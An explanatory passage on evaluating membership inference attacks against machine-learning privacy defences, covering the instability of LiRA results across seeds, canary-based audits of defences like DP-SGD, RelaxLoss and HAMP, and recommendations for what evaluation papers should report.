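Two runs can have nearly the same TPR and still flag different records. To test this, Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their LiRA evaluation of regularised CIFAR-10 models twelve times, changing only the seeds. Each run had 256 new models, and a record counted as flagged if LiRA identified it as a member in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

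They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of records on all the lists divided by the number on at least one. They also ranked the records in each run by how much training on a record typically raised its likelihood ratio, using medians over the models.

| Records selected | Jaccard, two runs | In all twelve runs | In at least one of twelve | Jaccard, twelve runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
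| Flagged at an FPR of 0.001% | 49.8% | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| Flagged at an FPR of 0.1% | 52.1% | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 50.2% | 134 | 1,153 | 11.6% |
| Top 2.24% of the ranking | 58.0% | 368 | 2,280 | 16.1% |
| Top 10% of the ranking | 71.6% | 2,633 | 7,851 | 33.5% |

When they also varied the training settings, the overlap fell further, to 2.5% over 16 runs with four different configurations.

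The 7.6% overlap understates how much the runs agree. At an FPR of 0.001%, a run flagged about 1,550 of the 50,000 records on average, and two runs shared 954 of them. Two random lists of that length would share about 48. The overlap also has to fall as more runs are added. If every record that could be flagged had the same two-in-three chance in each run, two runs would overlap by 50%, but twelve would overlap by only 0.8%. The observed overlap is about ten times that, so there must be a core of records that LiRA flags nearly every time and many others that it flags occasionally.

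A stricter rule did not make the list more stable. When Jebreel and Sánchez kept only records with no false positives among the 128 models trained without them, 90 records qualified in all twelve runs. When they also required at least 64 of the 128 models trained on a record to reveal it, no record qualified in all twelve. The requirement of zero false positives probably explains much of this instability. A record with an FPR of 0.5% has a 53% chance of meeting it in one run, but only a 0.05% chance of meeting it in all twelve. Strongly exposed records tend to have higher FPRs than others under a shared threshold, so the requirement can exclude the records it is meant to find.

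The full ranking was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.835 between runs. Records that made the top 1% in some run but not in another usually missed it narrowly. About 70% were still in the top 3% of the run that missed them, and 90% were in the top 6%. To get about 367 records that appeared in all twelve runs, the ranking needed a combined list of 2,280 records, less than half as many as the strict threshold needed. The comparison favours the ranking somewhat, since a median over many models is bound to be steadier than a rule that a single model can trigger. Even so, it supports Jebreel and Sánchez's advice to use LiRA for ranking records instead of trusting the short list from one run.

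### Combining seeds and attacks

In those experiments, every run had new targets as well as new shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* keeps the target model fixed and changes only the attack's own randomness, such as how it splits the data for its shadow models. The researchers ran seven attacks on image and tabular models, with 15,000 members and 15,000 non-members per target. They define two sets for each attack:

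- Coverage is the set of members that at least one instance of the attack finds, where each instance uses a different seed.
- Stability is the set of members that all instances find.

At an FPR of 10%, the average Jaccard index between two instances was below 0.4 for every attack except the plain loss attack, which involves no randomness. (Jebreel and Sánchez give the FPR for this result as 0.1%.) At an FPR of 0.1%, the stability of most attacks fell to fewer than ten members. Different attacks also found different members. With six instances of each attack at an FPR of 10%, two attacks generally overlapped by less than 40% in coverage and less than 10% in stability.

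As the paper concludes, an evaluation with one instance of one attack can miss exposed members. But coverage, the share of members flagged by at least one instance, exaggerates how many there are. Six independent instances of an attack that guesses at random with an FPR of 10% would flag 47% of the members and 47% of the non-members. Coverage is informative only when compared with the share of non-members flagged in the same way.

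The proposed ensemble does make that comparison. It runs four attacks with six instances each and combines the verdicts in two steps. Within each attack, it flags a record if any, most or all of the instances flag it, depending on the version. It then calls the record a member if at least one of the four attacks has flagged it. The researchers varied the instances' thresholds and measured the TPR and FPR of the combined verdict. These are the TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%:

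| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single instance | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Ensemble, any instance | 2.5% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Ensemble, most instances | 5.6% | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Ensemble, all instances | 5.0% | 28.0% | 0.9% |

(CINIC-10 is a larger set of small photographs, drawn from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.)

Some of the ensemble's gain may come from extra computation. Each LiRA instance used only 20 shadow models, so six instances used 120. A fair test would compare the ensemble with a single LiRA attack that uses 120 shadow models.

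One result should also be checked on fresh data. When the shadow models came from a different distribution than the target, all four single attacks had AUCs between 0.499 and 0.506, yet the ensembles reached 0.775 to 0.796. Combining instances averages out noise but can't create a signal. An AUC of 0.5 doesn't strictly rule out a usable signal, but such a large jump could also be an artefact of the evaluation. The evaluation used the target's own membership labels to set every instance's threshold and computed the reported rates on the same records. The paper recommends a held-out set for choosing the ensemble's configuration.

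### Noise in the attack or a risk that changes

Lists can be unstable because the attack measures a constant risk noisily, or because a person's risk changes each time the model is trained. The fixed-target experiments show that noise alone can cause a lot of disagreement. The twelve LiRA runs combine both causes because each run involved retraining everything.

Some evidence also points to real change between training runs. Hayes and colleagues estimated the probability that LiRA would classify individual texts in the training data of a 140-million-parameter language model as members. For many texts it was near 50%, with an average standard deviation of 0.143, so the classification could easily change with the seed and the target model. The seed also determines which texts come late in training, and those tend to be easier to detect.

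An evaluator can separate noise in the attack from variation in the risk itself by training several targets and running several instances of the attack against each. The attack is noisy if its instances flag different records on the same target. If they flag the same records on each target but those records differ between targets, the risk itself varies. Strongly exposed records may show little of either kind of variation. When the fixed-target researchers inserted 300 mislabelled canaries, LiRA and another attack that compares the target's loss with a shadow model's both became much more consistent, and the two attacks found nearly the same canaries.

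The distinction matters to a developer who wants to protect only the flagged records, for example by removing them. If the lists differ between runs because of noise, one run's list leaves out people who are just as exposed as those on it. The developer can use more shadow models, average the scores over several instances, and protect more of the top-ranked records, such as the top 5% instead of the top 1%.

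If the risk changes with the training run, a better attack will not make the list stable. The list may be correct for the audited model, but removing the listed records means training a new model, which will expose other people. The developer then needs a training method that protects every record. Meanwhile, the people exposed by a model already in use remain exposed, and Jebreel and Sánchez stress that unstable lists do not mean such a model is safe. Regular retraining adds to the risk. If each monthly version has an independent 10% chance of exposing a certain patient, the chance that at least one version exposes that patient within a year is 72%.

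## Comparing defences across papers

A paper that proposes a defence usually reports how far the defence lowers an attack's success. These numbers are hard to compare between papers because attack success varies widely even on undefended models. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 8.4% in Carlini and colleagues' main experiment and 10.3% in Jebreel and Sánchez's. Aerni and colleagues got 4% in their experiment with 20,000 models and 13.4% in another. A defended model with a TPR of 5% would look better than three of these undefended baselines but worse than the fourth.

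### What has to stay the same

To compare two defences, an evaluator has to hold five things fixed:

- **Data.** Both defences need the same training records and the same test records. Evaluators often train on only half of a dataset so that the other half can supply non-members, which lowers the model's accuracy and probably makes it memorise more. Extra public data also has to be available to both defences or to neither.
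- **Architecture.** Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, ran the same attacks on several networks trained on CIFAR-100. An attack that sets a separate confidence threshold for each class had a balanced accuracy of 65% against a four-layer network and 84% against a much deeper one.
- **Utility**, which usually means test accuracy. A model that gives the same answer to every input leaks nothing, but nobody would use it.
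- **Attacker access.** An attacker may see only the predicted label, the model's confidence in each class, or the parameters.
- **Attack strength.** Each defence should face the best attack the evaluator can find within the same limits, and this may be a different attack for each defence.

Defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence, because a defence can block one particular attack while another can still exploit the same leak.

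### Five defences under stronger attacks

Aerni and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10 under nearly equal conditions. Every model trained on the same 49,500 images plus a random half of 500 test images. Where a defence had a setting that traded accuracy for privacy, they chose the most private value that kept test accuracy at 88% or more.

HAMP trains a model to be less confident. When someone queries the model, HAMP also replaces its confidence scores with random ones, keeping the classes in the same order. LiRA depends on the confidence scores, so it found only 2.1% of the members among ordinary test images at an FPR of 0.1%. The adaptive attack ignores these scores. It queries the model on 18 shifted and mirrored copies of an image, checks which it classifies correctly, and uses shadow models to learn which patterns suggest membership. The adaptive attack's TPR was nearly three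 times LiRA's.

RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too low. Whenever the average loss on a batch of images falls to a chosen target, the training step pushes the loss up instead of down. This is close enough to ordinary training for LiRA to work without changes.

SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. For each training image, it collects predictions from ten models that did not train on that image, and a final model learns to imitate these predictions. SELENA's inventors proved that the collected predictions reveal nothing about an image's membership if the attacker asks only about that image. But the proof leaves out the effect of one image on another. Suppose the training data contain a bird with the wrong label "airplane" and a near-copy of that image. Some of the models that supply predictions for the near-copy have trained on the mislabelled bird and answer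 "airplane". The final model learns this answer, which reveals that the mislabelled bird was in the training data.

Data-free distillation first trains an ordinary "teacher" model on the private data. A generator then uses the teacher to produce synthetic images, and a "student" model learns from the teacher's outputs on them. The student is never trained on real images. Some earlier papers argued that this protects privacy because the synthetic images don't look like the training images.

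Self-supervised training departs from the usual training that LiRA assumes, although it was not designed as a defence. It first trains an encoder, without labels, to turn altered copies of the same image into similar lists of features. A simple classifier then learns the labels from these features. LiRA uses the classifier's confidence, but most of the memorising happens in the encoder. The adaptive attack therefore measures how similar the encoder's features are for altered copies of an image, since they tend to be more similar for training images. Against a version called MoCo, this raised the TPR on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6%.

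Aerni and colleagues also adapted the canaries to each defence. They used mislabelled images for HAMP, RelaxLoss and distillation, and unrelated photographs for self-supervised training. For SELENA, plain mislabelled images gave a TPR of 13.8%, and mislabelled images with a duplicate in the test set gave 52.7%. The table shows TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%, along with three versions of DP-SGD:

| Training method | Test accuracy | LiRA on ordinary images | Adapted test on canaries |
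|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
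| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Distillation had the lowest TPR of the five defences on ordinary images but the second-highest on canaries. Both tests used the LiRA attack, so the increase in TPR comes entirely from the choice of records. RelaxLoss and the high-accuracy DP-SGD model both had a TPR of 2.2% on ordinary images, but on canaries RelaxLoss's TPR was almost eight times the DP-SGD model's.

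All five defences clearly leak a lot, but their ranking is less certain. The canary figures for self-supervised training assume an attacker who can see the encoder's features, while the other attacks use only the model's outputs. SELENA's 52.7% is close to the most its test allowed, because the duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When every model trained on the duplicates, the TPR was 99.7%, although the researchers found no pair of near-copies in CIFAR-10 in which both images were mislabelled. HAMP looks best of the five, but LiRA found more than twice as many canaries when given HAMP's confidence scores from before randomisation. A more intensive label-only attack might also find many of these extra canaries.

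### DP-SGD at the same accuracy

A defence without a formal guarantee has to offer some advantage over differential privacy, and the usual claim is better accuracy. None of the original evaluations of the five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DP-SGD baselines typically add enough noise for a moderate guarantee, often with ε between 4 and 8, and lose much of their accuracy as a result.

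Aerni and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the other defences offer no guarantee. They reduced the noise until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the other defences, and used newer training techniques, such as averaging the gradient over several altered copies of each image. The resulting ε was about 3,600 for the medium-accuracy model and 180 million for the high-accuracy one. Even the smaller value allows a TPR of 100% at any measurable FPR, so the guarantee provides no practical protection.

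DP-SGD still protected the canaries much better than the other defences. LiRA found 9.5% of them in the high-accuracy DP-SGD models. The two defences with similar accuracy, SELENA and distillation, leaked 5.5 and 7.6 times as much. At about 88% accuracy, HAMP leaked ten times as much as the medium-accuracy DP-SGD model. One likely reason DP-SGD can protect data despite a worthless guarantee is that the proof covers an attacker who sees every training step and can choose the worst possible data. The attacker in these tests saw only the final model, trained on mostly natural images.

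The result depends heavily on how closely the accuracies match. Raising DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased its TPR on canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%. At the same 91.8% accuracy, distillation leaked only 1.1 times as much as DP-SGD. SELENA was more accurate than any DP-SGD model and leaked less than the most accurate one, though its canary test had the ceiling described above. The experiment therefore supports DP-SGD up to about 91% accuracy but shows no clear advantage beyond that. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no defence can do well at the highest accuracies without public data, because a model may have to memorise rare training images to recognise similar ones later.

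The experiment used one dataset of small photographs, and the researchers chose the canaries by judging where each defence was weakest. A better attack could raise any of the figures, including those for DP-SGD, for which the researchers knew of no adaptive attack that needs only the final model.

### Defences tested since

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, extended the canary test to CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. They followed the earlier training recipes and again placed 500 mislabelled canaries in random halves of 64 models. Besides the plain loss attack and offline LiRA, they tested a new attack that needs no shadow models. It compares the target model's confidence on a record with its confidence on similar images, in the version below computer-generated ones that it scores with an early saved copy of the model. These are the TPRs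 at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | RelaxLoss | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Loss attack | 23.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar images | 85.0% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiRA | 97.0% | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss attack | 99.3% | 72.7% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiRA | 99.7% | 98.3% | 13.9% |
| CINIC-10 | Loss attack | 22.9% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| CINIC-10 | LiRA | 91.3% | 78.5% | 4.4% |

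On CIFAR-10, an evaluator who used only the loss attack would conclude that RelaxLoss removes 95% of the leakage and protects almost as well as DP-SGD. With LiRA, the reduction is 29%, and RelaxLoss leaks nearly six times as much as DP-SGD. Every row used the same kind of canary, so this error comes entirely from the weak attack.

DP-SGD leaked far less than RelaxLoss on all three datasets, which partly answers the objection that the original study used only one. But all three datasets consist of small photographs, and two of the three researchers also worked on the original study. The table of results lists no accuracies, so it doesn't show how much the extra protection reduced accuracy.

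Other researchers have found that static tests overstate how well defences work against other kinds of attack. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for a language model. A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on the text used to build it, so it can leak membership too. Removing the most revealing tokens lowered a naive attack's AUC to 0.548, but an attack adapted to the removal reached 0.694. Another defence, which removed rare tokens, lowered the best adaptive attack's AUC to about 0.59, but the vocabulary lost roughly 115,000 tokens.

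*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) covers attacks that reconstruct what a model has learned about a person's face. Adjusting the attack's optimisation to each defence raised the measured leakage by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. Some of the largest increases were for recent defences with the best claimed results, so a ranking based on the unadjusted attack would have been badly wrong.

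Researchers have also used canaries in other settings. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) used mislabelled images as canaries to test systems in which many computers train models together, and measured TPRs of up to 100% at an FPR of 1%. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested an additional defence for DP-SGD, partly with mislabelled images. In audits of CIFAR-10 models with formal limits on ε between 2 and 10, the defence reduced the lower bound on ε to about zero in almost every case. At a limit of 2, the audit had found nothing even without the defence, so it could not have detected an improvement. A bound near zero can also mean that the attack was too weak.

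### Do evaluations understate or overstate the risk?

The case studies suggest that averages and weak attacks make defences look too good. Other researchers argue that evaluations exaggerate the danger, because they attack overfitted models, give the attacker ideal knowledge and assume that half the tested records are members. In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues require a real threat to satisfy five conditions:

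1. The training data could reveal something sensitive about a person.
2. The model's training accuracy is at most ten percentage points above its test accuracy.
3. The model's test accuracy is within 5% of the best published result.
4. At least 95% of "member" verdicts are correct at a base rate of 10%.
5. The attack is affordable. An attack that needs two or more additional models counts as high-cost.

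Jebreel and colleagues applied these conditions to 13 attacks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 had a gap of more than ten points. Of the 50 with a reported test accuracy, 38 used models that were too inaccurate. Only seven combinations passed both tests, and no attack met conditions 2 to 5 together. They conclude that developers should not accept the accuracy loss from differential privacy just to stop these attacks, since even one percentage point can matter in medicine.

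Jebreel and Sánchez tested a less demanding alternative, ordinary measures against overfitting, which reduced LiRA's TPR by a factor of 6.2 on average over their datasets and attack variants. With transfer learning added, the average factor was 28, and test accuracy usually improved.

The criticism of the target models is fair and also applies to the five case studies. Jebreel and colleagues take 99.5% as the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a competitive model needs about 94.5%. None of the defended models in the case studies reached that. The transfer-learning models reached 97.0%, but they started from a network trained on a large image collection. Aerni and colleagues excluded pretrained networks because they wanted to protect all the training data.

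The low leakage of the transfer-learning models is also an average over all records. LiRA's TPR against them was 0.52% at an FPR of 0.1%, lower than for any of the five defences on ordinary images. But distillation's TPR was also low, at 1.3%, and was a poor guide to how much its canaries leaked. Testing the transfer-learning models with canaries would show whether they protect the most exposed records.

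The condition that limits an attack's compute is harder to justify. LiRA fails it because it needs dozens of shadow models, but the same models can be used to test thousands of records, and the attack based on similar images needs no shadow models. A developer who audits their own model can also use more compute than an outsider.

For the first condition, Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership can reveal a hidden field with certainty only if the training data cover the whole population, because otherwise the known details might belong to someone else. But if the data cover everyone, membership is not secret. This is a good argument against treating every membership leak as an attribute leak. It is weaker when everyone in a dataset shares a sensitive trait, as in a cancer study, and they accept in their review that revealing membership in such a dataset can violate privacy.

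### Audits and attackers

Part of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues separate two modes of evaluation. In audit mode, the evaluator knows which records are members and uses this to find the best settings for an attack. In attack mode, the attacker must estimate the settings from similar data and shadow models. On CIFAR-100, LiRA's balanced accuracy was 74.2% in audit mode and 67.5% in attack mode. An attack that uses a regression model to predict a threshold for each record scored 80.5% in both modes.

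Aerni and colleagues ask how badly a training method could expose a record, which is a question for an audit. Jebreel and Sánchez ask what an outsider could reliably conclude. For the same model, the answer to the first question can be alarming and the answer to the second reassuring. Against RelaxLoss, at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA has a TPR of 2.2% for a typical record and 74.1% for a record as exposed as the canaries. If a person has a 1% chance of being in the training data, a "member" verdict is correct about 18% of the time for a typical record and about 88% of the time for the more exposed one.

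The two modes address only the part of the dispute about the attacker's knowledge of the settings. The two sides also disagree about which records and models to test. To choose between defences, a developer should rely on audits with canaries, since a defence that works only because today's attacker lacks information may fail against a better-informed one. To decide whether reducing the remaining leak is worth a loss of accuracy, the developer also needs to know what a realistic attacker could do with that leak.

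Besides balanced accuracy and the TPR at a low FPR, Chen and colleagues use a third measure, for someone who must not miss any members, such as a copyright owner searching for copied works. It is the share of non-members that the attack rules out while missing at most 0.1% of members. Their results for DP-SGD on CIFAR-100 show how much the choice of attack and measure matters:

| Attack | Training | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Non-members ruled out, missing 0.1% of members |
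|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Ordinary | 74.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| LiRA | DP-SGD | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence threshold per class | Ordinary | 81.9% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| Confidence threshold per class | DP-SGD | 70.3% | 3.1% | 28.0% |

If LiRA were the only attack tested, DP-SGD would look almost perfect. The simpler attack still had a balanced accuracy of 70% and could rule out more than a quarter of the non-members. This doesn't show that LiRA is weaker in general, because Chen and colleagues used five shadow models and LiRA needs far more. Some of the numbers are also noisy. In their separate comparison of the two modes, LiRA scored 50.0% against DP-SGD in audit mode and 54.2% in attack mode, which could not happen if the audit had found the best settings.

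### What a paper should report

Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, recommend that every evaluation of a language model report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or less, check whether the attack's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and compare the attack with random guessing or a simple loss-based attack. Only one of the four studies they compared in detail reported the TPR and FPR. They also recommend separate results for each training stage and model type. A model that learns by filling in hidden words gives an attacker different signals from one that learns by predicting the next word, so an attack's success on one doesn't carry over to the other.

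These recommendations are more useful than the single combined score that Baidoo and Diboo also propose. That score averages an attack's output over members and non-members together, so a perfect attack and a useless one can score the same. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack that gives every member 1 and every non-member 0 averages 0.5, and so does an attack that gives every record 0.5.

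Jebreel and colleagues ask for training and test losses, the number of members found, running costs, and the variation between runs. The need is real, since 24 of their 61 combinations lacked the figures to check for overfitting. The following list combines these proposals with the checks from earlier sections:

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| How the evaluator chose members and non-members, and the blind baseline's score | Mistaking a difference between the sets for leakage |
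| Training set size, public data and architecture | Crediting the defence with the effect of a different model |
| Training and test accuracy and loss, with and without the defence | Overlooking lost accuracy or an overfitted target |
| What the attacker can see and knows | Comparing a restricted attacker with a stronger one |
| Each attack, its number of shadow models and its adaptation to the defence | Mistaking a weak attack for a strong defence |
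| The same attacks' results without the defence | Crediting the defence when the attack never worked |
| TPR at a low FPR, the full ROC curve and the AUC | Missing either a few exposed people or a weak leak about everyone |
| TPR on canaries or the most exposed records | Hiding individuals in an average |
| TPR and FPR for each relevant group | Hiding a group in an average |
| PPV at several base rates, for claims about outside attackers | Assuming that half the candidates are members |
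| Which data set the thresholds and attack settings | Reporting success that comes from fitting the test data |
| Counts of false positives, intervals and several training runs | Reading chance as a difference between defences |
| DP-SGD at the same accuracy, with its ε and δ | Beating a baseline that nobody would use |
| For attribute inference, an imputation baseline and control records | Counting population patterns as leakage about members |

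Here is an invented abstract: "Our training method protects image classifiers against membership inference. On CIFAR-10, attack accuracy falls to 51%, close to random guessing, while test accuracy falls by only three points, compared with fifteen for DP-SGD with ε = 8."

With equal numbers of members and non-members, an accuracy of 51% could mean that the attack is slightly better than random guessing for everyone, or that it identifies 2% of members with no false positives and calls everyone else a non-member. Among 25,000 members, that 2% would be 500 people. If the test used only 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from about 49% to 53%, so there might be no leak, or a larger one than the 51% suggests.

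The abstract doesn't name the attack or give a result for an undefended model. If the same attack had an accuracy of 52% on an undefended model, the defence achieved almost nothing. If the defence hides the model's confidence, as HAMP does, a label-only attack might still succeed. The comparison with DP-SGD is unfair because the DP-SGD model is twelve points less accurate.

A more informative version, also invented, might read: "On CIFAR-10, our method has a test accuracy of 91%, compared with 94% without a defence. We added 500 mislabelled canaries, each to the training data of a random half of 64 models. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA finds 12% of the canaries that are members, and a label-only attack designed for our method finds 31% (95% interval over training runs: 27% to 35%). Without the defence, LiRA finds all of them. With DP-SGD at the same accuracy as our method, LiRA finds 10%, although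 ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee." A developer can see from this version that the method reduces the leak, and that DP-SGD reduces it further at the same accuracy.
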